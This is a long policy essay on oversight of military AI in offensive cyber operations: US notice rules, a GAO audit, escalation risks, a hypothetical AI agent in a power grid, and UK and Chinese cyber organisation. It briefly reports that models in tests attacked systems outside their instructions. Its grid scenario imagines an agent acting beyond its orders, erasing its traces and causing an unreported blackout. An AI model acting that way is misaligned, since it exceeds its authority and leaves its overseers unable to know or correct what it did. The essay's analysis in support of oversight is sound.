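Politico reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg created the classified Technology Support Office with a memo of 14 April 2026, merging two secret programmes that had worked on sabotaging foreign technology since 2023. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April*, its work includes custom hacking tools, supply chain interference, and deceptions that lead an adversary to install faulty parts in its weapons. The office reportedly has no authority to run clandestine operations, but prepares tools and plans that military and intelligence organisations would use under their own authorities. The press accounts don't mention frontier models, so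 the office is relevant here as a test of how the rules treat tool builders, not as an example of an AI task force.

Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the report's claims were "simply not true" and that its sources were either badly misinformed or deliberately misleading. He did not publicly specify which claims he meant. He also said the department would give the committees the information they needed for oversight.

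Politico had internal records and spoke to 12 current and former officials, according to Antena 3's *Pentagonul a înființat în secret o agenție „de elită”*, a Romanian retelling of the story. The accounts include the date of the memo and the name of the man chosen to lead the office, which the Pentagon could easily have refuted, so the office probably exists in some form. The anonymous claim that only a few congressional staff have heard about it is harder to judge, since even people who worked with the office may not know whom the department briefed. Some of the officials feared that the administration had kept the office quiet to avoid scrutiny of work that could harm civilians or relations with China. Others thought such an office was badly needed.

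If the reporting is right, the critic is mostly correct about notices. Section 395 would not apply until another organisation, such as Cyber Command, used one of the office's tools. The quarterly results of legal reviews would also omit some tools, because section 396 covers only reviews by the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, and the office sits under the Pentagon's intelligence undersecretary. If a spy agency used a tool in a covert action, neither section would require notice to the defence committees, though the intelligence committees should learn of the finding. A sabotaged physical part might not count as a cyber capability.

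Section 485 might close part of the gap. In 2024 Congress turned a monthly counterterrorism briefing into a quarterly one that also covers irregular warfare and "other sensitive activities conducted by the Department of Defense". The September 2026 copy of PolicyRisk's *Quarterly Briefings on Counterterrorism Operations, Irregular Warfare, and Sensitive Activities* has the same wording. Building tools to sabotage foreign weapons seems to fit that phrase, but Congress did not define it, so the Pentagon largely decides what to include in the briefings.

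A former senior Pentagon official quoted in TechRadar's *The Pentagon has a covert tech sabotage agency* asked who approves such work, who oversees it, and who is "read in" (allowed to know the secret). The answers are a little clearer for the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE, since a military department would conduct a legal review of the weapon before its first use, though only after the company had built the agent.

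### Money, classified briefings and inspectors

Defenders of the present system reply that Congress can ask questions even when no operation has taken place. Every office needs money each year, and the defence committees see classified budget documents. One former intelligence official put the contracts linked to the Technology Support Office at $1.5 billion or more, which would be hard to hide from the people who approve the budget. If the office's work belongs to a special access programme, the Pentagon's most restricted category of secret, the law also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees 30 days before the programme starts. For the most sensitive programmes, the Secretary can limit reporting to the committees' senior members. This would be consistent with few staff members having heard of the office, although nobody has said publicly whether its work falls into that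 category.

Other parts of the military also have reasons to alert Congress. Cyber Command and Special Operations Command reportedly objected while the office was being set up because they worried about their own budgets.

The fiscal 2026 act strengthens this kind of control for AI. In their yearly assessments of the budget that Cyber Command controls, officials must now review its spending on AI and check it against the milestones in the AI roadmap. Lawmakers who doubt that the command is following its own plan can cite these assessments. Congress can also put pressure on officials. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House and Senate bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and notes that the Senate version would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

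The reply is convincing about Congress's ability to find out that a programme exists, but less so about its ability to learn how the programme is designed. A budget line for "cyber weapons" gives a staff member the cost and perhaps the purpose, but rarely shows whether the agent needs human approval before it acts. Someone with the right clearance has to think to ask, and few members of Congress or their staff have both the clearance and the technical knowledge. Mandatory Pentagon reports on AI, such as the incident reports the House wants, would depend less on someone thinking to ask.

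Inspectors and auditors can examine AI development directly, without waiting for an operation. The DoD Inspector General (2024) examined the Pentagon's chief AI office, which leads the department's AI strategy and runs no combat operations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify its AI workforce.

One internal check, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has become weaker. Congress created it in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons perform in realistic conditions, and no weapon may go into full production without its approval. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended its contractor support, calling much of its work "redundant", according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The office was then evaluating more than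 230 weapons. Even with a full staff, it would probably not have prioritised small software prototypes. Congress has since required the Secretary, under the fiscal 2026 act, to send it a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams, which play the attacker in weapons tests.

### The GAO's audit of responsible AI

The GAO published an audit on 14 October 2026 of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. These are six tenets from a 2021 memo that call for department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo rather than a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Project teams understand that the tenets are important, but a team that doesn't follow them isn't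 breaking a rule.

The division that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council where the services and agencies compare problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department had trouble applying the tenets during that gap and could have used its help. The council has resumed but has no charter, and the GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

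The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, and four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. This is the most worrying for a cyber command, because tests at home can't cover every foreign network.

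The survey sampled only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not know its monitoring plan. The reported examples involve battlefield target recognition, surveillance processing and tactical decision support. The survey is therefore evidence of the department's habits, but it doesn't show how Cyber Command or Army Cyber Command treats its agents. Army Cyber Command does have its own governance board.

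The GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two older recommendations, on who handles AI collaboration and on identifying the AI workforce. Officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the chief AI office was restructuring under the Pentagon's research and engineering undersecretary.

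## Whether AI makes cyber conflict more likely to escalate

Congress usually learns of an offensive operation after it has ended. How much this delay matters depends on how the target reacts in the meantime. A badly judged operation does limited harm if foreign governments nearly always respond to a cyberattack by cleaning up their computers and complaining, but it could start a war if they might respond with missiles.

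### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

Many scholars think cyber operations seldom lead to escalation. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan give several reasons in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). An attacker usually needs secret access that takes months to gain, so a government can rarely retaliate hard right after being hit. The effects tend to be limited and temporary. The attacker can deny responsibility and the victim can pretend not to have noticed, so both can avoid a public confrontation. A government that chooses a cyberattack over an airstrike may also be showing restraint, and the other side may understand it that way.

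History mostly supports the view that cyber operations rarely lead to war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off an airstrike and reportedly approved a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead, and the two countries did not go to war. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and cost companies billions of dollars. Western governments responded by publicly blaming Russia, imposing sanctions and filing criminal charges.

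In survey experiments for *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to American respondents. They varied whether the enemy used hackers, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons, while keeping the effects the same. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable, which suggests that something other than the size of the damage made them hesitate.

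However, surveys of the public may not show how presidents would act in a crisis. The historical record also contains no known case of one nuclear power seriously damaging another's infrastructure by hacking during a military confrontation. The record is therefore good evidence about peacetime but much weaker evidence about such confrontations, which worry people most.

The argument that cyber conflict is unlikely to escalate therefore depends on four conditions, any of which AI could weaken: effects stay limited, preparation is slow, both sides can deny or ignore what happened, and the target sees the operation as restrained.

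### The claim that AI removes the limits

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) challenge the first condition in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, whose title refers to hostile activity short of armed conflict. They argue that cyber operations have had limited effects because the people who carry them out can develop only so many targets and exploits at a time. Their argument is conceptual and draws on case studies of past conflicts and published tests of AI models, with no experiments of their own.

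In the cases Bahrami and colleagues examine, cyberattacks helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was already much stronger, as Russia was in Georgia in 2008 and the United States was in Venezuela. In Ukraine in 2022, Russia attacked communications and energy systems, but the effects were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. Bahrami and colleagues draw on the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who found that speed, intensity and control work against each other. A team that hurries, for example, tends to cause less damage or lose control of it. They think AI agents can improve all three at once, because a command could run more campaigns without hiring more people.

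One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If hackers disable 10 electrical substations a day and repair crews can restore 12, the outages stay small. If AI agents raise the attackers' rate to 20 and repairs stay at 12, the number out of service grows by eight a day and reaches 80 after ten days. Each outage is still reversible, but repairs can't catch up while the attacks continue at that rate.

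Nobody has measured this ratio in a real conflict, and the attackers' side of it is harder to sustain than the example implies. The owners will disconnect machines and change passwords after the first day, so each new substation takes more work to attack. Crews can also go to the substations and restore power by hand, as they did within hours after hackers cut it to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015. The tests of AI models that the paper relies on mostly measure how well a model breaks in, not how much lasting damage it can do. The paper recommends more aggressive offensive testing, and its two lead authors work for Dreadnode, which builds offensive AI agents, and Cisco, which sells security products.

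Even if predictions of the damage are right, escalation doesn't necessarily follow. In Kreps and Schneider's experiments, the public was less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other attacks with the same effects. But a president whose country had been without power for ten days would be under much more pressure than a survey respondent.

### Responses faster than leaders can decide

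Slow operations give leaders time to call each other before a conflict escalates. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by almost a tenth and mostly recovered in just over half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Paul Scharre warns in *Army of None* (2018) that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war" in the same way. A stock exchange can suspend trading to stop such a fall, but no one has the power to make two opposing militaries pause.

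For this to happen in cyberspace, AI agents would have to attack and counterattack within minutes or hours, and each government would have to give its agents standing permission to act inside the other's networks. Exchanges that fast are becoming plausible, at least against weakly defended targets, but there is no public example of a government giving such permission. Project Griffin's agents are meant to act on the Army's own networks, where blocking a connection threatens nobody. The "predefined triggers" planned for ECHOTRIBBLE come closer to standing permission, but the Army has not published what may set them off.

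A counterattack at machine speed also needs access prepared beforehand. If the attack comes from an unfamiliar group, the defending agents have to break into its systems from scratch, and may find only a rented server in a neutral country. AI shortens this preparation but doesn't eliminate it. Leaders can keep their time to decide as long as they don't authorize counterattacks in advance, but in a crisis they might do so for fear that the other side already has.

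### Damage to third parties

An operation that harms a third country removes two of the conditions that help prevent escalation, since its effects are no longer limited and the victims may not want to keep quiet. It can also bring in allies. NATO declared in 2021 that the combined effect of several serious cyberattacks might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack, which would allow members to invoke the mutual defence clause. AI agents that run many small operations at once make it easier for effects to accumulate in this way.

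NotPetya spread from machine to machine regardless of whose they were. An AI agent can recognise that it has reached a hospital and stop. But it can also choose a route nobody foresaw, and in tests, models have already attacked systems outside their instructions. Whether AI agents raise or lower the risk of escalation will depend on how a command builds and supervises them.

NotPetya is also the best evidence that spillover alone doesn't lead to war. It harmed companies in many countries, including NATO members, but none of their governments treated it as an armed attack. Spillover probably angers more governments without making any of them much more likely to use force, unless people die or the damage reaches a military system during a crisis.

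### Espionage mistaken for preparation to attack

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan describes how two governments can frighten each other without wanting to. One breaks into the other's networks to learn what its hackers are planning. The other finds the intruder and no longer sees the operation as restrained. Because it can't rule out that an attack is coming, it responds with intrusions of its own.

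In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton applies the problem to the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders. Some satellites and communications links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a country may mistake spying on its troop movements for an attempt to disable its warning systems before a nuclear strike. Its leaders might then disperse their missiles or, in the worst case, consider using them before losing control of them. Even a small risk of this matters because it could lead to nuclear war.

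AI could make escalation more likely mainly by increasing the number of intrusions. Suppose defenders discover 5% of all intrusions. If a country's spies carry out 20 a year, defenders find one on average. If agents let the same staff carry out 200, defenders find ten, and each discovery is another chance for them to misread the intent or for the intrusion to come to light at a terrible time. Agents that choose their own route through a network may also enter a nuclear system without anyone having decided that they should.

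Governments have had time to get used to being spied on. When American officials found Chinese hackers in US infrastructure, including power grids, in the campaign known as Volt Typhoon, they publicly accused China, warned companies and removed malware from infected equipment. They did not respond with military action, so a discovery of this kind does not lead to it by default.

AI might also help protect the most dangerous systems. In August 2026 the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to break into the networks that control nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. An easier safeguard would be for nuclear powers to order their own agents to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems, and to build the prohibition into the harness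 wherever they know which machines to avoid.

### Pressure to use a flaw before it disappears

A commander with hidden access usually has good reason to wait, partly because the access took a long time to prepare. If AI helps defenders find and fix flaws quickly, the access may be gone by the time a war starts. Because a replacement would also be slow to prepare, the commander may want to use the access while it still works.

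The pressure to attack early depends on how many of their known flaws commanders expect to lose by waiting. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, they would lose about 0.5% in a month-long crisis. Even at 50% a year, they would lose only about 6%, and few commanders would start a fight to avoid that. But if an AI company released a strong new model during the crisis and half of the flaws became known within weeks, commanders would expect to lose much more by waiting. An emergency order to patch every government network could have the same effect, even if the government giving it only wanted to protect itself.

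Easier discovery also reduces the pressure to use a flaw before losing it, because a command whose models can find ten more next month has less reason to worry about losing one today. That pressure is probably greatest on a weaker state that has one hard-won way into an important network and no frontier model to find another.

### News of the other side's task force

Competition between governments affects the conditions less directly, by giving each side a reason to expect the worst from the other's intrusions and to use agents before testing them properly. News reports can add to this. Headlines about the 2026 Cyber Command and NSA task force overstated its offensive role, and a Chinese analyst who relied on them would probably report the creation of an attack unit.

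American officials already cite China as a reason to develop AI quickly. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, some people in the administration replied, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead of roughly six months, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, has said it would not be misplaced to compare AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

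There is no public evidence that China or Russia changed its plans because of the May 2026 reports. Both had large hacking programmes long before, and in 2022 Congress had told the Pentagon to plan for AI in offensive operations. News of a task force may add a little urgency to a competition that would exist anyway. A published mandate that set some limits would give foreign analysts better information than a leaked email, though they would have reason to doubt it.

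### An agent in the power grid

Suppose country A and its neighbour B are arguing over an island, and both have sent ships. Months ago, A's cyber command placed an AI agent in the network of a power company in B, with orders to map the network, keep a way in and switch nothing off. To avoid detection, the agent sends A only one short report a day, at midnight. At 2 a.m. on Monday, the company's monitoring software detects a strange login near the computers that control the power supply.

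| Time | What B can know | What A can know |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. | Someone has used a real employee's login from an unusual machine | The agent was still mapping the network at midnight |
| Monday, midday | Which machines the intruder reached, as far as the logs show, and that the power is still on | Nothing new |
| Tuesday, just after midnight | It has disconnected the affected machines but may have missed a copy of the agent | The nightly report is missing, because of discovery, a fault or routine maintenance |
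| The following weeks | The probable culprit, from the servers used and its own spies | That B has found the agent, if B protests or A's spies hear of it |

The important decisions come on Monday and Tuesday, when B doesn't know who is responsible but will suspect A because of the island. Firm attribution usually takes much longer. The United States, for example, publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya eight months after the attack. Meanwhile, A doesn't know there is anything to explain.

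B's engineers might find the agent's orders in plain language, which older malware rarely contains. Even an order like "Switch nothing off" would offer limited reassurance, because A could change it the next day, or someone could have planted the text to mislead investigators. If the model runs on a distant server, the orders may not be on B's machines at all.

Bahrami and colleagues describe how Caracas briefly lost power as American forces came into Venezuela. B's generals would also remember this, so they could see an intruder near the power controls as an early sign of a landing on the island.

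B still has safe choices. The company can cut its control systems off from other networks and run them by hand for a while, which costs money but doesn't threaten A. B would most likely expel the agent, put its forces on somewhat higher alert and complain later, which is roughly what sceptics of escalation would predict.

The danger rises if the agent, cut off from A, tries to erase its traces and accidentally restarts a controller, leaving a town without power for 20 minutes. A didn't order this and won't learn of it from the agent. B sees a blackout that began a day after it started investigating, with A's ships nearby. If B's president calls, A's president may never have heard of the agent. Even after finding out, A would have to admit to the intrusion to explain the accident, and B couldn't check the explanation. If the town also had a radar that warns of nuclear missiles, B's leaders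 might not feel able to wait for an explanation.

Using an AI agent instead of human hackers for an intrusion adds two problems. The attacking state knows less about its own operation, and the target state can't assume that the attacker intended everything the agent did. Frequent contact with the agent would reduce both problems but would make the agent easier to detect.

### Precision, attribution and deterrence

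AI could also make cyber conflict safer. A model that traces which machines depend on which others could help planners switch off a radar without affecting a hospital on the same power supply. Precise attacks were already possible without AI. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, infected many thousands of computers but was designed to damage only particular centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. This took long preparation and detailed knowledge of the target, and AI might reduce the work required. But commanders who trust an attack to stay small may order it more often, so the total number of accidents might not fall even if each operation causes fewer.

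Better attribution would help countries like B. AI can compare the traces of an intrusion with thousands of earlier cases, which could cut the weeks of uncertainty to days. But an attacker could use the same tools to imitate another country's habits, down to its working hours and language. Spies with access to the attacker's systems would be harder to fool. AI is therefore likely to improve attribution most for countries that already have good intelligence services, and to leave smaller countries more exposed to false trails.

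According to the deterrence argument, governments will avoid attacking a country that could do serious damage in return. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang extend this argument to the AI race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect no country to try to seize a monopoly on advanced AI if its rivals can sabotage the project, for instance by hacking.

Cyber weapons make poor threats, however, because a government that reveals one shows the enemy what to repair. Bahrami and colleagues point out that the Pentagon conceded in its 2023 cyber strategy that capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation have little deterrent effect on their own. AI may reduce this problem a little, since a country with an excellent model could be feared for its ability to find new ways in, without revealing any particular one. Deterrence by defence looks more promising, because an attacker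 who expects to be found quickly and to do little damage has less reason to try, and better-defended networks don't threaten other countries.

### The US–China dialogue

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that some Chinese officials had privately talked about arms control for AI, though no one knew how it would work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said China seemed more interested in AI arms control than in talks on nuclear weapons or missile defence because it saw that the gap in capability might favour the United States.

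The US and China discussed AI in New York on 20 September during economic talks before a summit, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

 

At the White House later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Crisis communications may matter more for escalation than the AI dialogue, since a call between countries like A and B would probably go through military or political leaders.

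On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, and said they would alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

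On 20 November, the day after that meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the promise. In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the foreign ministry's version mentions no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American government hasn't explained whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

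If approving the operation is enough, the promise would allow almost everything in the published American plans, including an agent that works alone after an officer launches it. A quiet intrusion into a power company might not count as a "major military operation". The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons was narrower but clearer.

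Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had been reluctant to add any in September. By early December neither government had publicly reported holding a separate session of the dialogue or opening the incident channel. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the session due by November.

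An incident channel would be most useful when a country has lost control of an agent and wants to warn others. It would be less useful when a spy service sent the agent on purpose, because a warning would expose the operation. In the grid scenario, A might use the channel after the blackout but probably not before it. The two governments could make the channel more useful by agreeing in advance that a warning is not an admission of hostile intent.

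Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Working through some scenarios together would be a modest task for the dialogue, and neither side would have to reveal its tools. The presidents are next due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

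## How other countries organise AI for cyber offence

The United States publishes budget requests, laws and testimony that mention AI in offensive cyber operations. Other governments publish much less, and most of their announcements about AI concern cyber defence. Some assign hacking to a military command and others to an intelligence agency, which affects how easily operators can get a frontier model and who outside the organisation would know they were using it.

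### The UK's National Cyber Force

Britain set up the National Cyber Force in 2020 to carry out its offensive cyber operations. Its staff come from the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), according to the force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). Once the force is fully grown, the ministry and the intelligence agencies will supply roughly equal shares of the staff. Its commander is a two-star officer or a civil servant of similar rank, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Cyber Force* (2025).

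In November 2026 General Rob Magowan, head of Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, confirmed that the command conducts offensive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Anews' *UK confirms offensive cyber operations targeting Russia, China, Iran, North Korea* (2026) describes this as the first public confirmation by a senior commander. Magowan said those countries needed to know that their own operations would have consequences.

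Unlike US Cyber Command, the NCF does not defend networks. Conrad Prince, a former deputy head of GCHQ, stresses this difference in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues for RUSI, a London defence think tank, with funding from the NCF. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) protects British networks, but it is part of GCHQ, which also supplies a core part of the NCF. The conflict between patching a flaw and exploiting it therefore still arises inside one agency. GCHQ published its procedure for such decisions in 2018, and a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC oversees it. Cyber Command's critics would like a defender to hold a similar position in Washington.

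The National Cyber Force (NCF) also has a wider remit than a military command. Besides supporting the armed forces, it disrupts terrorist groups and criminal gangs and removes images of child abuse from public websites. Its central idea, the "doctrine of cognitive effect", is to change how adversaries think and behave by interfering with the technology they rely on. For example, if a foreign army's map system shows a few units in the wrong place every week, officers may stop trusting it and check everything by radio. That slows them down for months, whereas engineers will replace a system that stops working. The NCF says it often gets the greatest effect by influencing adversaries in this way, though it keeps destruction as an option.

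Published AI tests are a poor guide to how well AI could undermine an adversary's trust in its own information. Testers can verify that an agent has taken control of a practice network, but not that it has made officers distrust their maps. Britain's National Cyber Force acknowledges that even its own staff find it hard to tell whether an operation has changed an adversary's behaviour. AI could still help prepare such operations, for instance by working out which false entries an officer would notice.

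In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Force (NCF) committed itself to three principles. Its operations must be accountable, meaning legal and ethical; precise, meaning timed and targeted using a deep understanding of the network; and calibrated, meaning that planners assess the likely impact, including the risk of escalation. The NCF also promised to use predictable and controllable tools. It did not mention AI, but an AI agent that chooses its own route through a network would have trouble meeting this standard.

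### A proposal to drop "precise"

A serving NCF official, identified only as DW, has argued publicly for changing the principles so that the force can use such agents. DW wrote a chapter for the RUSI collection in a personal capacity, so the chapter doesn't represent government policy.

DW points out that the owner of a target can patch it within hours. A tool built for that one target then fails, and the planners have to choose another target and prepare from the beginning. AI tools could instead adapt to the change or attack again quickly. DW therefore proposes replacing "precise" with "proportionate". Commanders would set the limits of acceptable harm, and within them operators could use "autonomous and intelligent tools" that switch from the planned target to another that becomes available.

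DW notes that the Ministry of Defence accepted in 2022 that human control of an AI system doesn't always require real-time supervision. But the ministry was discussing defence, and according to DW, Britain doesn't yet seem ready to loosen such constraints on offence.

The proposal is convincing about what is lost when operations fail, but it underestimates how much precision helps the people in charge. If ministers approve an attack on a propaganda server and the agent finds that the owner has patched it, the agent might move to a backup machine that turns out to hold a clinic's appointments as well. British officials would have the same problem as an American commander whose agent enters a water company's network. If the agent may switch only to machines that staff have already assessed, the operation is still precise, with a longer list of targets.

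Authorisation would also have to change. The NCF's operations need warrants or authorisations under laws such as the Intelligence Services Act 1994, and ministers approve them. To cover a target that nobody has picked yet, a minister would have to approve a class of targets and trust the tool to stay within it.

Andrew Dwyer, an academic who contributed to the collection's conclusion, warns that Britain's reputation as a responsible actor could suffer if automation is not managed carefully. Prince considers the commitment to responsible behaviour essential to keeping public permission for such operations in a democracy. DW would answer that a principle nobody can follow against a fast-changing target will become irrelevant. The chapter is the clearest public argument from inside a non-American cyber force for something like ECHOTRIBBLE, but it describes no programme to build one.

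### AI elsewhere in the British system

GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, came closest to an official statement about operations in a 2026 speech, when she said the agency was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations", according to ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*. Since GCHQ supplies much of the NCF's expertise, some of these tools may reach its operators. But the uses she listed were improving algorithms, translating foreign languages and finding useful items in large amounts of data, all of which belong to intelligence analysis.

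Her main announcement was GCHQ's blueprint for a national defensive system of AI agents that would spot threats to energy, water, healthcare and other essential services. The system should be running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. The NCSC imagines "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend in real time, according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. Building red agents would give GCHQ experience that is also useful for attack, even if nobody uses the agents abroad.

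The British armed forces have a separate programme that connects AI with offensive operations. In 2025 Defence Secretary John Healey announced a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command and more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", due by 2027, as Ward reported in *British military to launch £1bn cyber and AI army to strike back* for the radio station LBC. A sensor on a ship or in space would identify a threat, and the military would disable it with an aircraft, a drone or an offensive cyber operation. The AI would help connect sensors with weapons and could offer a commander a cyber operation as one of several options, but it would not necessarily do any hacking.

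The new command, now called the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, is separate from the NCF and doesn't change its authorities, according to a June 2025 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). The force has more than 700 staff and sends teams abroad to look for hackers who are preparing to attack British military systems. The teams go only with the host country's agreement, and often need the defence secretary's approval. The force's commander, Major General Mike Fayers, told The Times that AI had cut the time available to fix some vulnerabilities from a few days to "double-digit minutes", according to ITPro's *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals*. He was describing the threat his force faces, and didn't say that his teams use AI to attack.

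### Who oversees the National Cyber Force

In Britain, the foreign secretary and the defence secretary are jointly accountable for the National Cyber Force (NCF), and the National Security Council sets its priorities. This reflects the force's mixed staff, but it could slow the adoption of a new AI tool if the two ministers disagreed about the risks. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense is responsible for both Cyber Command and the NSA.

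Three outside bodies scrutinise the UK's National Cyber Force (NCF). The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews the use of several legal powers involved in cyber operations, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversees the NCF's policies, spending, administration and operations. In principle, the committee could ask directly which AI models the NCF uses and how much they may do on their own.

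British law has no equivalent of the American duty to notify legislators within 48 hours. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can normally examine a particular operation only after it has ended, and only if it is of significant national interest. An AI agent that stays in a foreign network for years could delay this examination, just as it could delay notification under the American rule.

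The committee also says it is too dependent on the government it oversees. Its chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*. He objected that the Cabinet Office controls the committee's staff and resources. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra budget the committee wanted and was working with it on a better operating model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The extra money would let the committee hire someone who understands AI agents, but it wouldn't resolve the dispute over who controls the staff.

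### China's Cyberspace Force

In April 2024 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015. In its place, the Cyberspace Force took over cyber operations, the Information Support Force runs the military's information networks, and the Aerospace Force handles space.

All three answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Communist Party supervises them through its own political and disciplinary system, and no legislature or court independent of the Party examines their operations.

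When China announced the Cyberspace Force, the defence ministry's spokesman said it would strengthen the defence of the country's cyber borders and promptly detect and counter intrusions. Countering an intrusion could include acting in the attacker's network, as it does under American doctrine, so his description does not rule out operations abroad.

Foreign analysts put more emphasis on offence than the official description does. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, concludes that the reorganisation centralises expertise in offensive cyber and electromagnetic warfare. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute sees the wider restructuring as a way to improve joint operations in a conflict over Taiwan or further afield, according to The Washington Times (2026). These descriptions and the official one could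 all be true, since Cyber Command both defends and attacks.

### State security and its contractors

Civilians do much of China's hacking. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service, runs its own espionage operations and often hires companies to carry them out. In February 2024 someone leaked internal files from one of these companies, i-Soon. In 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers. According to the indictment, i-Soon billed the security services between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

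This market makes it hard to say which Chinese organisation would adopt AI first. In the United States, a general had to form a task force to find out how commercial models could run on secret networks. A Chinese contractor paid for each inbox it breaks into has a financial reason to try any model that cuts its costs, and needs no order from the army. If it runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, no AI company can see what it is doing. The state gets the results without setting up an AI programme that outsiders could notice.

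China can also draw on many skilled people. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* describes hacking competitions, universities, training ranges and cyber militias that lead into the MSS and the PLA, at a scale "that reaches into the hundreds of thousands". Research institutes also develop tools and supply them directly to the state. AI may therefore do less to relieve a shortage of experts in China than in the United States, though it could still make each team faster.

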